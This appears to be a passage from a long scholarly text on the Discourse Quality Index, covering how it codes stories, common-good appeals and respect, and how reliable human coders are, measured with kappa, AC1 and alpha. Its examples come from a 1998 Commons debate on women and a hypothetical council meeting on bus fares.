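Fair rules of debate may not be enough to remove the inequality. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, Pottle argues that the concepts and interpretations speakers draw on disproportionately reflect the perspectives of advantaged groups, which makes it harder for marginalised people to be heard even under the best rules. His argument is about deliberation in general, but it also applies to the DQI's rule about unstated links. A homeowner who says "build flats there and house prices will fall" can rely on everyone to understand why that counts against building. A woman who looks after her disabled brother might say "move the clinic to Thursdays and I lose my only free hour", and listeners who have never cared for anyone may not see why that counts against the move. She has to explain the link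 that the homeowner can leave unstated, or she gets the lower code.

There is also evidence that stories are useful in deliberation. Francesca Polletta and John Lee studied public discussion after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a passage that the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki quotes, they report that the ambiguity of stories was surprisingly useful to people with marginalised views. This is awkward for the DQI because the same ambiguity would tend to keep the stories at a 1. A coder can't give a 2 for an unstated link while there is reasonable doubt about its meaning.

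However, Jaramillo and Steiner found that personal stories could lower the level of discussion among the Colombian ex-combatants as well as raise it. They also mention a study of a Swiss parliamentary committee that spent eight sessions on a language bill. Many members told personal stories at first but told fewer as the sessions went on. Perhaps the stories showed members what was at stake and members then turned to arguments, but the decline in stories can't prove this.

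One way to meet the objection is to count stories as justifications. Jaramillo and Steiner say the DQI already does this if the speaker links the story to the issue under discussion. On that reading, C might score more than 1, since the story is plainly about bus fares. The other way is to give stories their own code, as the 2009 revision does. *Storytelling (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)* (Heinbach, 2022) collects several versions. Tobias Zimmermann used a scheme based on the DQI to code 1,176 online comments and 381 letters to German local newspapers about renaming streets and squares. He distinguished contributions with no story, with an unfocused story, with a story as the only justification for the demand, and with a story supporting a further justification.

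Studies differ in how they code stories. Zimmermann counted only the writer's own experiences, so he would not have recorded C's story, which is about C's mother. Katharina Esau and two colleagues, who used a yes-or-no code for 2,164 online comments, also counted the experiences of people the writer knows, so they would have recorded it. Heinbach and Lena Wilms used two codes, one for whether a comment contains a story and another for whether the story supports a position.

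A separate code seems the better solution. It records both that C argued very little and that C reported a hardship seen up close. Counting the story as a justification would hide the difference between C and someone who gave a full inference. But the extra code helps C only if people who use the scores look at it. A researcher who reports only the level of justification will still rank C two levels below D, whose main point was that people who pay less have more money.

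## Scoring appeals to the common good and respect for others

A speaker who argues carefully for a tax cut on his own street can reach the same level of justification as one who argues carefully for clean water across the country. DQI coders therefore also record whose good a speaker appeals to, under the heading "content of justification". Three more codes cover respect, and the last two cover whether people could speak freely and whether they looked for a compromise.

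### Group interests and the common good

Coders have four codes for the content of a justification:

- 0, group interest: the speaker mentions one or more groups or constituencies.
- 1, neutral: the speaker refers explicitly neither to a group's interests nor to the common good.
- 2a, common good in utilitarian terms: the speaker appeals to the greatest good for the greatest number.
- 2b, common good in terms of the difference principle: the speaker appeals to helping the least advantaged, an idea that comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

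A coder can give 0, 2a and 2b to the same speech, even though the codes are numbered like a ranking. Only code 1 excludes the others. Steenbergen and colleagues expected many speakers to mix narrow interests with wider ones, and thought the balance between the two was often interesting in itself.

Coders look for fairly literal signs. For 2a, they look for a phrase such as "the best for society" or another statement about costs or benefits to the community as a whole. For 2b, a reference to a group that is clearly among the worst off, such as poor women, is enough, even if the speaker doesn't say "most disadvantaged".

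Jackie Ballard, a Liberal Democrat who spoke in the 1998 Commons debate on women, received all three codes. In the official record, Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1998), she describes a constituent, a single parent on income support with a six-year-old child, who had found a job at £200 a week. The woman would lose her benefit on her first day at work and then wait a month for her first pay. Ballard received a 2b for requesting back-to-work benefits "for the many people in that situation" and a 2a for saying that forcing carers out to work was not "in our best interests as a society". She also received a 0 because single parents and carers are groups.

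Ballard was asking for help for people much poorer than a Member of Parliament, so the 0 doesn't mean she was being selfish. The same words that earned her the 2b were enough for the 0. All 56 speeches in the debate got a 0, which is unsurprising because the debate was about women and mentioning any group was enough.

Later coders seem to have required more than a mention before applying the code. Bächtiger and Lindell report that in 3,202 speeches from parliamentary debates in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and Britain, coders found group interests in only 5 percent and appeals to the common good in about 15 percent. The subjects of those debates, which included abortion, economic policy and animal welfare, may explain part of the drop from 100 percent to 5, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, so comparing studies requires checking how each team used the code.

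Steenbergen and colleagues also use a simpler yes-or-no version, which they include in their overall index. A speech gets a 1 if it appeals to the common good in either sense and a 0 otherwise. This removes the odd ranking of neutral speeches above those that mention a group. It also gives equal credit to two ideas of the common good that can conflict. Suppose a council could run a new road through a poor estate and save 30,000 drivers five minutes a day. One councillor supports the road because most people would gain, and another opposes it because the families on the estate already have the least. Both get a 1, and their disagreement about what makes a decision good is recorded only in the separate codes 2a and 2b.

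### The dispute over self-interest

Deliberative theorists disagree about whether people should argue from self-interest at all. Steiner (2012), in *Common good and self-interest in deliberative justification*, calls this the main controversy over the content of justifications. Habermas wanted speakers to overcome their "egocentric viewpoint", though he allowed them to state their own interests if they justified them from a wider point of view. Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin argue that a shopper can ask which product she likes best, but a voter should ask what is good for the country, because she helps to choose leaders who will affect millions of other people. They accept that what is good for the country is often good for her too.

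Jane Mansbridge and colleagues challenged this tradition in 2010. They noted that theorists had defined deliberative democracy "in opposition to self-interest", and they gave self-interest a place within it. If they are right, a scale with the common good at the top builds in a contested value. One parliament may then score higher than another only because its members talk more in the way one school of theorists prefers. Liu's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), left the content code out of a shortened DQI for this reason.

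Letting people speak about their own interests can help a group find the common good. Suppose a council wants to build a bus depot beside a row of houses, and a resident says, "I work nights, and I'd never sleep." She appeals only to her own good, but if people like her keep quiet, the council can't find out how the depot would harm them, and so can't work out which site is best for everyone. Her neighbour also wants to sleep, but he has learned to object that the depot would harm "the whole city", so his objection is coded 2a, as an appeal to the common good.

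Steenbergen and colleagues had already answered this objection in 2003 by allowing appeals to self-interest if the speaker shows that the interest fits the common good. The resident can therefore talk about her sleep if she also explains why sparing her would be acceptable to everyone else. This sensible condition makes the theory behind the DQI less strict than the objection implies.

However, the coding rules don't test whether speakers show that their interests are compatible with the common good. Suppose the resident adds that an empty site by the ring road would suit the buses just as well. She has done what the theory requires, because she has given a reason to think that the others lose nothing if she gets what she wants. But she has not mentioned the city or society, so a coder looking for explicit references might still record no appeal to the common good. Her neighbour got a 2a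 for three words, although he gave no reason to support them.

There is also a little evidence that people still talk about group interests when deliberation is good. Bächtiger and Lindell describe a Swiss parliamentary committee that met behind closed doors in the 1990s to discuss a constitutional article on languages. Independent coders judged that four sequences of the debate came close to the deliberative ideal. In these sequences, 31 percent of the speeches appealed to the common good, about twice the average for the parliamentary debates, and 12 percent appealed to group interests, also more than twice the average. However, there were only 100 speeches, and the subject was how language groups should live together, so groups were bound to come up.

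A system that learns values from reasons should probably keep 0, 2a and 2b as unranked labels. It needs information like the resident's remark about her sleep and the fact that she did not claim to speak for anyone else.

### Three kinds of respect

The DQI has separate codes for respect toward groups, other people's demands and counterarguments. Coders do not apply all three to every speech.

| Respect toward | When coders score it | Codes |
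|---|---|---|
| Groups that the policy is meant to help | Every speech that contains a demand | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks either way; 2: at least one positive remark |
| Other people's demands | Always, unless there is only one demand and the speaker supports it | The same as for groups |
| Counterarguments | Only if someone has raised one or the speaker anticipates one | 0: ignored; 1: acknowledged, but with a negative remark and no positive one; 2: acknowledged without comment; 3: acknowledged and valued |

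Lorna Fitzsimons, of Labour, got a 2 for respect toward groups when she called women's organisations "the unsung heroes of our communities". The coders found no explicitly disrespectful remark about any group in the debate, which seems generous. Teresa Gorman, a Conservative, adapted an Oscar Wilde line to say that one baby was a misfortune and two looked like carelessness. According to Hansard, she was talking about young women who have children on their own, but in the same speech she praised the women engineers and scientists she had met that week. The codebook has no rule for choosing which group to score. If it is women in general, she deserves a 2, but if it is single mothers, the 2 is much harder to defend.

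Steenbergen and colleagues had to take their example of a 0 from another debate, held in March 1997. Labour's Brian Wilson pointed out that many homeless people in England were Scottish or Welsh, and asked whether this undermined the nationalist argument that England prospers at Scotland's expense. The coders took him to imply that the Scots use nationalism to get more aid than they should. But Wilson seems to have been attacking a nationalist argument, and his remark is much milder than Gorman's.

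The second code, for respect toward demands, depends even more on how a coder hears a remark. Margaret Hodge had implied that a woman should be responsible for women's issues in government. Bernard Jenkin asked whether it would be going backwards to create "man-free zones" after trying to abolish woman-free ones. The coders heard sarcasm and gave him a 0. They were probably right, but Hansard shows that Gillian Shephard, the fellow Conservative he was asking, answered seriously that she did not think this was the Government's intention.

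An attack on the people who make a demand also counts as disrespect for the demand. For example, Debra Shipley, of Labour, said that the Tories were as out of touch in Europe as in Britain. At the other end of the scale, Robert Syms, a Conservative, got a 2 for saying that the Labour government was taking "a positive step forward" by having a range of ministers consider women's needs. Both coders thought the code applied to 29 of the 56 speeches. In most of the others, the speaker agreed with the demand.

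The third code, for counterarguments, applied to far fewer speeches. There were only five in which both coders saw a counterargument for the speaker to respect or ignore. That is surprisingly few for five hours of debate in which members constantly interrupted each other, and it suggests that the coders interpreted "counterargument" fairly narrowly.

The debate nevertheless provided an example of each code. Syms had said that women's position was better than ever and improving. Jane Griffiths, of Labour, replied that she disagreed if he saw reason for complacency, and got a 0 because the coders judged that she had not addressed his claim. Michael Fabricant, a Conservative, got a 1 for his reply to Barbara Follett, of Labour, who had explained the difference between positive discrimination and positive action. He said that she was "absolutely right", and then that she knew everything about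 illegal discrimination because her own party had practised it. A coder who took his first remark literally would have to give him a 3.

Gorman got a 2 for replying "I hear what the hon. Lady says" when Laura Moffatt, of Labour, told her that women tend to run into trouble a little later in life, when they have children to look after. Harriet Harman, the minister who opened the debate, got the 3. When Jacqui Lait asked her how the government would fund equal pensions given that women live longer than men, Harman said that this was "an important issue" that the pensions review was discussing with actuaries.

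Griffiths's 0 and Harman's 3 are hard to reconcile. Griffiths did go on to answer Syms. According to Hansard, she granted that many women were doing well, gave the number of women in the House as evidence, and said that many others were held back by problems with money, childcare and housing. Harman praised the question and moved on without saying how the pensions would be funded.

The codes come out this way because coders score how warmly a speaker receives a counterargument, not whether the speaker answers it. On Liu's scale, a speaker gets a 1 for acknowledging an opposing position and a 2, the top code, only for engaging with the reasons behind it. Harman would probably get a 1 and Griffiths might well get a 2. Liu's scale fits the purpose of the code better. Steenbergen and colleagues want speakers to respect counterarguments because nobody can weigh alternatives without doing so, and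 Griffiths did more weighing than Harman.

### The one-positive-remark rule

The rules give praise more weight than criticism, so a negative remark lowers the code only when there is no positive remark alongside it. A speaker who makes one positive remark about a group gets a 2, however many negative remarks go with it. A speaker who says something positive about a counterargument gets a 3, even after disparaging it.

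A landlord might tell a housing committee that tenants are noisy, careless and always late with the rent, but that he admires how they look after each other's children. He would score 2 for respect toward groups, while a landlord who said only that tenants are sometimes late with the rent would score 0.

Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that giving the top code for a single positive remark is crude. They say that coding the balance between positive and negative remarks would be more precise, but coders had struggled with such five-point scales. The rule is also easier to defend in a parliament, where members have little to gain from praising the other side. Bächtiger and Lindell report explicit respect toward counterarguments in about 12 percent of parliamentary speeches and disrespect in about 24 percent. (The three percentages they give for parliaments add up to 107, so these figures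 are only approximate.) If positive remarks are that rare, we may learn something about the speaker from a single one. The rule is less reliable where positive remarks are common, and a speaker who knows the rule can earn the top code with one sentence.

### Politeness as a convention

Steenbergen and colleagues considered a fourth respect code, for politeness toward other speakers, but advised researchers to use it with great care. Institutions often have rules of conduct that require politeness, and people who follow them may feel no respect at all.

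The Commons is full of such courtesies. Members call each other "honourable" even while insulting each other, and Follett thanked Fabricant for his courtesy in giving way just before she attacked his argument. Harman welcomed two interruptions with the same sentence, saying she looked forward to the gentleman's intervention. Another member told Gorman, "I very much admire the hon. Lady", and then challenged her to name one minister who had said what she claimed.

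These polite formulas can still affect scores even though the index has no code for politeness. Ministers call a question important when they have no answer ready, and Harman may have been doing the same. If so, she received a 3 for valuing a counterargument when she was only being polite. One remedy is to check whether the remark would fit almost any question. Harman's phrase would, but "You are right that women live longer, and we have not yet worked out how to pay for that" would fit only Lait's.

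Conventions also make it risky to compare one setting with another. In Gerber and colleagues' data on the EuroPolis discussions, 4 percent of the citizens' contributions were disrespectful, 16 percent showed explicit respect, and the other 80 percent got the middle code. Bächtiger and Lindell compare these figures with the parliamentary ones and conclude that citizens seem to achieve an ethical goal of deliberation that politicians often miss. They may be right, but some of the difference may come from the conventions of each setting, and the codes don't measure how much. The citizens were strangers talking with a facilitator present, and most people in that position are polite. Members of Parliament speak in front of voters who expect them to attack the other party.

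### Participation and constructive politics

Speakers often all get the same code on the remaining two indicators. For participation, a speaker gets a 0 if they say that an interruption disturbs them, or if a formal decision cuts them off, and a 1 otherwise. Running out of speaking time does not count. All 56 speeches in the debate on women got a 1. At one point during Fitzsimons's speech, members were talking so loudly that the chair told them he wanted to hear her, but she did not complain herself, so she got a 1.

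Liu leaves this indicator out too, because participation hardly varies when a presiding officer decides who speaks. The people who have the most difficulty taking part usually don't appear in the transcript. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that Members of Parliament face only mild restrictions and that researchers would need additional codes for settings that shut some citizens out. Steiner's later codes for speaking time and for signs that a speaker feels constrained partly meet that need.

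For constructive politics, coders give a 0 to speakers who stick to their positions, a 1 to those who propose a compromise that belongs to another debate, and a 2 to those who propose one that fits the current debate. Steenbergen and colleagues illustrate a 1 with an example from the US House of Representatives in 1996. A Republican named Campbell opposed a higher minimum wage and suggested a larger tax credit for low earners instead, although the tax code was not under discussion. They illustrate a 2 with Michael Foster, a Labour MP who wanted to ban hunting with dogs. He offered to let dogs flush foxes out of cover for people to shoot, for the sake of Welsh sheep farmers.

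Every speech in the debate on women scored 0. Liu expects low scores wherever parties oppose each other in public. The procedure also contributed, because members were formally debating a motion to adjourn the House and so had no text to amend or policy to vote on.

However, one exchange recorded in Hansard comes close to a 2. A Conservative objected that a planned tax credit for working families would usually go to the husband. A member of another party asked whether he would support it if the money went to the woman unless the couple jointly chose otherwise. This was an attempt to meet his objection, but the chair cut her off for taking too long, and he told her it would not work.

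### Coding the four statements

The four speakers at the council meeting on bus fares scored 3, 3, 1 and 3 for level of justification. The table gives their codes for the common good and for respect.

| Statement | Content of justification | Appeal to the common good | Respect for groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: make buses free | 0 and 2a | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B: keep fares | 0 and 2a | 1 | 1 | 3 |
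| C: make buses free | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: make buses free | 0 and 2a | 1 | 2 | 0 or 3 |

A mentions cleaner air for "the whole city" and B mentions slower travel for "the whole city", so both appeal to the common good in the utilitarian sense. Both also mention groups, such as people without cars. A coder could add a 2b for A on the ground that people kept out of work by bus fares are among the worst off, but this would not change the yes-or-no code.

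C talks only about C's mother, who walks home in the rain because she can't pay the fare. She may well be among the least advantaged, but C doesn't mention any group. Ballard also began with one constituent, but earned a 2b by going on to speak of the many people in the same situation. D says that free buses are "best for society", which is almost word for word one of the phrases that coders look for. D doesn't explain how society as a whole would benefit, but the rules don't require an explanation.

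A, B and C say nothing explicitly good or bad about bus riders or any other group, so they get a 1 for respect toward groups. B calls the point about people without cars fair, but that praises the argument, not the people. D says, "I admire bus riders," and gets a 2. Nobody comments on the opposing demand, so respect toward demands is 1 wherever it applies. All four speak without complaint and get a 1 for participation. They get a 0 for constructive politics because none of them offers a compromise. A fifth speaker who proposed free travel for people looking for work and fares for everyone else would get a 2 for constructive politics.

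A speaks first and anticipates the worry about the budget, while B replies to the point about people without cars. Each calls the other side's concern fair, so each gets a 3, although neither answers the concern. On Liu's scale they would probably get the middle code. C ignores B's earlier warnings of fewer and slower buses, so C gets a 0.

D is the difficult case. D says, "I value every concern raised," after B has made two arguments against free buses. A lenient coder would take "every concern" to include B's arguments and give D a 3 for expressly valuing them. A strict coder would give D a 0 for ignoring the counterarguments, since D names none of them and could have said the same sentence without listening to anyone. The coders cannot easily compromise on a 1 or 2, because those codes are for speakers who acknowledge a counterargument and then criticise it or leave it without comment,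 and D does neither.

Real coders split similarly. In Liu's study, two trained people coded the same 200 contributions to Commons debates on public safety, and one gave the top code for counterarguments to 47.5 percent of them, the other to 1 percent. The first accepted any substantive engagement with an opposing view, even if the speaker had reframed it, while the second required an explicit rebuttal that named the view. Liu considers both readings defensible and blames the wording of the codebook, which left unclear how to code objections that a speaker anticipates or positions that a speaker names and then dismisses.

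The strict reading of D seems better, because a sentence that would fit any meeting can't show that D weighed what people said at this one. The 2003 codebook does not require this reading, but a team could add a rule that a counterargument counts as acknowledged only if the coder can identify it. Under that rule, A and B would keep their 3s and D would get a 0.

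## Checking whether human coders agree

Coders might disagree about D's last sentence. If such disagreements are common, a score depends as much on who did the coding as on what the speaker said. Researchers therefore have at least two people code the same text separately and measure how much they agree.

### From training to a final code

Coders first learn the codebook. In Liu's study of Commons debates on public safety, the coders were Liu, who had written the codebook, and a collaborator. Both spent two training sessions on practice transcripts that were not part of the test, then each coded all 200 contributions without seeing the other's codes.

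Steenbergen and colleagues also resolved coding disagreements through discussion. Two of them, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, separately coded the Commons debate on women and wrote comments justifying their codes. After calculating agreement from these codes, they met, reread every speech on which they differed and discussed it until both were convinced that one code was right.

Researchers have to calculate agreement before the coders discuss their codes, because afterwards the coders agree on everything. The final codes are probably better than either coder's first attempt, since discussion catches slips such as an overlooked sentence. But the published agreement figures measure the first attempts, and nobody checked whether another pair of coders would have reached the same final codes after discussion.

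### Measures of agreement

Suppose two coders score the level of justification in the four statements about bus fares. The first gives A, B, C and D the codes 3, 3, 1 and 3. The second gives them 3, 3, 2 and 3, so the coders differ only on C, by one level.

Percent agreement is the share of statements to which both coders gave the same code, here 75 percent. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because both coders give mostly 3s and would often match even if they assigned their codes at random.

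Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder used each code the same number of times but assigned the codes at random. Each coder gave a 3 to three quarters of the statements, so both would give a 3 by chance 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 of the time. They used no other code in common, so *p*ₑ is 0.56 and kappa is (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

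Weighted kappa gives partial credit for codes that are close but don't match. With linear weights on a scale from 0 to 3, codes one level apart get two thirds of the credit for a match, and codes two levels apart get one third. The disagreement over C is small, so weighted kappa is higher than unweighted kappa, at 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from pooling all the codes and pairing them at random. It works for any number of coders, for ranked or unranked codes, and when some codes are missing. In its simplest form, which counts every disagreement equally, alpha for the four statements is 0.46.

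Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of luck:

*p*ₑ = (1 / (*K* − 1)) × Σ π*ₖ*(1 − π*ₖ*)

*K* is the number of codes on the scale, and π*ₖ* is the average share of texts to which the coders gave code *k*. AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains. When nearly every text gets the same code, this estimate approaches zero, while kappa's approaches 1. For the four statements, the estimate is 0.14 and AC1 is 0.71.

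A single disagreement over C can therefore produce an agreement score anywhere from 0.43 to 0.75, depending on the statistic. Many researchers describe their scores with labels that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The labels don't apply to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing AC1 with kappa.

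### The 2003 test

Steiner and Steenbergen each made nine judgments per speech for the 56 speeches, because the content of a justification can receive up to three codes. They agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments, or 91.5 percent, a rate that Steenbergen and colleagues call excellent.

That total somewhat overstates the index's reliability. Three of the nine judgments were the same for every speech, because nobody complained of an interruption, everybody mentioned a group and nobody offered a compromise. Without those 168 easy matches, the coders agreed on 293 of 336 judgments, or 87 percent.

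| Judgment | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by luck | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1.000 | – | – | – |
| Level of justification | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.30 | 0.716 |
| Group interests | 1.000 | – | – | – |
| First appeal to the common good | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.44 | – |
| Second appeal to the common good | 0.964 | 0.837 | 0.78 | – |
| Respect toward groups | 0.875 | 0.746 | 0.51 | 0.747 |
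| Respect toward demands | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.31 | 0.855 (29 speeches) |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0.893 | 0.559 | 0.76 | 0.791 (5 speeches) |
| Constructive politics | 1.000 | – | – | – |

Steenbergen and colleagues do not print the figures for luck, but anyone can recover them by turning the formula for kappa around:

*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

For level of justification, agreement corrected for chance is (0.732 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) = 0.30. The coders gave the same code to 73 percent of the speeches, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about 62 percent. For counterarguments, the corrected figure is (0.893 − 0.559) / (1 − 0.559) = 0.76. The coders agreed more often on counterarguments than on justification, though chance alone would still have produced most of those matches.

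They would have happened because most speeches had no counterargument to answer. Both coders marked the indicator as inapplicable to the same 46 speeches. In each of the other ten, at least one coder saw a counterargument, but the two gave the same code to only four. In five, only one coder saw a counterargument, and in the last they disagreed about how the speaker had treated it.

The rank correlation, which measures whether two coders put the speeches in a similar order, does not show this problem. For counterarguments, it covers only the five speeches in which both coders saw something to answer and leaves out the five in which only one coder did. Steenbergen and colleagues convert the correlation of 0.791 into a reliability of 0.883 and call it "outstanding". The conversion works out as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which estimates how reliable the two coders' codes are when added together. One coder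 working alone would be less reliable, and five speeches are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The test is also limited to one debate, and Steenbergen and colleagues say that the results apply only to that debate. In addition, both coders had helped to invent the index. People who design a scale together talk through hard cases, and they may come to share an understanding that isn't in the written rules. The 2003 figures show that two of the index's makers could apply it consistently, but someone with only the codebook might apply it less consistently.

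### Coders who did not invent the index

Later studies checked coder agreement on other kinds of speech. Himmelroos (2017), in *Discourse Quality in Deliberative Citizen Forums*, scored discussions from November 2006 among randomly selected people from the Turku region of Finland about whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. He tested agreement on 84 contributions. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had language models play Korean citizens and debate policy in groups of six. Two of the researchers, both native Korean speakers, independently scored 105 of the 630 turns, one from each round of each debate. The only preparation they reported was a short written clarification of each scale.

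The table compares the results with those from 2003. The last column covers respect toward counterarguments in the 2003 study, engagement with counterarguments in Liu's study, and reciprocity (whether a speaker responds to what others have said) in the other two.

| Study | Statistic | Justification | Common good | Respect | Answering others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen and colleagues | Kappa | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
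| Himmelroos | Percent agreement | 75% | 93% | 96% | 82% |
| Liu | AC1 | 0.78 | – | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Liu | Weighted kappa | 0.12 | – | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Jang and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Himmelroos does not correct for chance agreement, but a rough correction is possible because he reports how often each code occurred in the whole forum. For example, 94 percent of contributions contained no explicit disrespect, so two coders assigning codes at random at that rate would agree on 89 percent of contributions. If the 84 test contributions resembled the rest, kappa was between roughly 0.6 and 0.7 on all four indicators. The 96 percent agreement for respect is then about as good as the 82 percent for reciprocity. It also reflects only three disagreements among the 84 contributions.

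The Finnish result suggests that coders can apply the index to the talk of ordinary citizens about as consistently as its makers applied it to Parliament. The other two studies are much less encouraging, at least judging by their weighted kappas.

In *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, Gillespie and Goddard (2023) reviewed 67 studies of online discussion, which used 123 text-based indicators of its quality, and found "mid-low reliability" overall. Their review covers many measures besides the DQI, but it suggests that researchers should expect lower reliability than the 2003 figures show.

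### Why the figures are so far apart

Liu's two rows come from the same codes, so the gap between them is due entirely to the choice of statistic. Liu registered weighted kappa as the main measure before coding began, then switched to AC1 because the codes bunched together, and reports both. When almost every text gets the same code, kappa can be low even though the coders nearly always agree, a known problem called the kappa paradox.

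Kappa and AC1 give very different results for respect for groups. Liu gave the middle code to 89 percent of the contributions, the collaborator gave it to 94 percent, and they agreed exactly on 88 percent. Kappa's formula estimates that they would agree on 84 percent by chance. Their actual agreement was only slightly higher, so unweighted kappa is about 0.24. AC1's formula estimates chance agreement at 8 percent, so AC1 is about 0.87 for the same codes.

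Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. AC1 better indicates whether a second coder would give a contribution the same code, which is almost certain here because the code is nearly always a 1. To judge whether coders can pick out the unusual contributions, kappa is more useful, and these coders mostly couldn't. Liu found explicit respect in 16 contributions and the collaborator in 12, but the totals imply that they chose the same contribution at most five times. Kappa therefore matters more for studying differences between speakers.

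The paradox explains less of the low kappas on Liu's other two indicators. By the same calculation, chance would produce exact agreement on 46 percent of contributions for justification and 48 percent for counterarguments, far below the earlier 84 percent. The weighted kappas of 0.12 and 0.05 on those indicators mainly reflect real disagreement. For 85 of the 200 contributions, Liu gave the top code for counterarguments and the collaborator gave the bottom one. On justification, kappa fell from 0.62 in 2003 to 0.12 in Liu's study. This is a fairer comparison than one using Liu's AC1 of 0.78, which makes agreement look higher than in 2003.

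Training may explain part of that fall, since Steiner and Steenbergen had spent far longer with the scale than two practice sessions allow. But poor training would presumably lower agreement on every indicator, and Jang and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.64 on respect and 0.19 on justification after the same training.

The wording of the codebook seems to matter more. Himmelroos kept the 2003 definitions of the levels of justification almost word for word, though he merged the top two, and his estimated kappa of 0.58 is close to the original. Liu rewrote the definitions, so that a 1 became "a single weak premise" and a 2 became "a recognisable argument with an identifiable premise". If a member says that the police should not use facial recognition because it invades people's privacy, one coder could call that a weak premise and another a recognisable argument, and neither would be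 misreading the rule. Under the 2003 wording, coders make a narrower judgment about whether the speaker explains how the proposal leads to the result. Liu and the collaborator split between a 1 and a 2 on 43 contributions, more than a fifth of the total.

It probably didn't help that Liu had written the codebook and knew what its phrases were supposed to mean, while the collaborator had only the wording to go on. In 2003 both coders knew the codebook as its writer would.

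Jang and colleagues' annotators also seem to have read their scale differently. One gave the turns an average of 1.36 for justification and the other 2.39, about one level higher on the four-level scale. Yet both thought justification got worse as the debates went on. The first annotator's average fell from 1.97 in the opening round to 1.11 in the third, and the second's from 2.66 to 2.14. Coders like these can still help a researcher judge which of two sets of speeches is better justified, but they are much less useful for scoring a single statement dependably.

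A narrow range of quality could also lower agreement. If all the speeches are about equally good, coders' ordinary mistakes can be larger than the differences between speeches. The debate on women included every level of justification. Jang and colleagues' turns were probably more alike, because one model wrote them all and was told to state a view in two to four sentences. Liu capped contributions at 200 words, which leaves less room for the long arguments that earn a 3. The collaborator gave only one 3, while Liu gave 19. Still, a narrow range cannot explain why one annotator's average was a full level above the other's.

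None of these studies changed one thing at a time, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed to the gap. A good start would be to have the same new coders score one debate twice, once with the 2003 definitions and once with Liu's. Publishing a table of how often each pair of codes occurred would also help, because readers could then calculate whichever agreement statistic they preferred. Releasing every individual code, as Liu has done, is better still.

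### The trouble with justification

Coders have particular difficulty judging reasons. Level of justification had the lowest percent agreement in the 2003 test and in the Finnish forum, and the lowest kappa in Jang and colleagues' study. The exception was Liu's study, where coders agreed less on counterarguments than on level of justification.

The same weakness appears outside the DQI. In *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, coders judged comments posted under American television news on YouTube and Twitter. They agreed on 84 percent of comments for incivility, with an alpha of 0.67. For rationality, which meant giving reasons or background information, they agreed on 70 percent, and alpha was only 0.23. The coders only had to decide whether certain things were present, not whether an argument was complete, and they still found it hard.

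Coders may agree more easily on incivility than on the quality of a justification because they can often point to the word that makes a remark rude. To judge a justification, they have to reconstruct an inference, decide which missing steps the audience would have filled in, and judge whether the result is complete. Coders who disagree at any of these points can end up assigning different codes.

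Coders agree more often when the judgment is coarser. Shizgal and colleagues had two annotators rate 162 three-turn exchanges as either high or low in deliberative quality. The annotators agreed on 148, with an alpha of 0.79. But a single high-or-low rating can't show whether an exchange was well reasoned or merely friendly, and a system that learns from people's reasons would need to distinguish the two.

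## Combining the codes into one score

A researcher who wants to rank speakers or compare debates may combine the codes for each speech into a single number, called a composite score. The simplest way is to add up the codes. That makes sense only if they measure the same underlying quality, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

### When to add codes

The codes in a combined score have to vary. In the Commons debate on women, the codes for participation, constructive politics and group interests never varied, so Steenbergen and colleagues left them out. Including them would have added the same number to every total.

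The codes also have to correlate. If speakers who justify their demands fully also tend to be respectful, both codes may be signs of one underlying quality, and their sum should measure it better than either code alone. If the two are unrelated, a middling total could come from a rude speaker who gives excellent reasons or a courteous speaker who gives none.

Three codes covered all 56 speeches and varied: level of justification, the yes-or-no code for the common good, and respect toward groups. Justification and the common good correlated at 0.821, and each correlated with respect toward groups at 0.781, for an average of 0.794. These are polychoric correlations, which treat each code as a rough reading of a hidden continuous quantity and estimate how strongly the hidden quantities correlate. Steenbergen and colleagues then calculated standardized alpha, which measures how well a set of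 codes hangs together (Krippendorff's alpha, by contrast, measures agreement between coders):

α = *k* *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

With *k* = 3 codes and an average correlation *r̄* of 0.794, alpha is 0.920, close to the maximum of 1. This alpha describes the hidden quantities, and the codes are coarser, so the sum of the codes is probably somewhat less consistent.

Differences in speech length could also explain the high correlations. One good passage is enough to raise any of the three codes, so someone who talks for ten minutes has more chances to give a second justification, mention society and praise a group than someone who interrupts for ten seconds. Main speakers averaged 5.48 out of 6 on the sum of the three codes, and everyone else averaged 2.94. Those averages imply that main speakers gave 23 of the 56 speeches. A gap that wide between the two groups would make the codes correlate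 across the whole debate even if they were unrelated within each group. The gap may also explain some of the difference between the parties, whose averages were 3.48 for the Conservatives, 4.44 for Labour and 5.50 for the Liberal Democrats.

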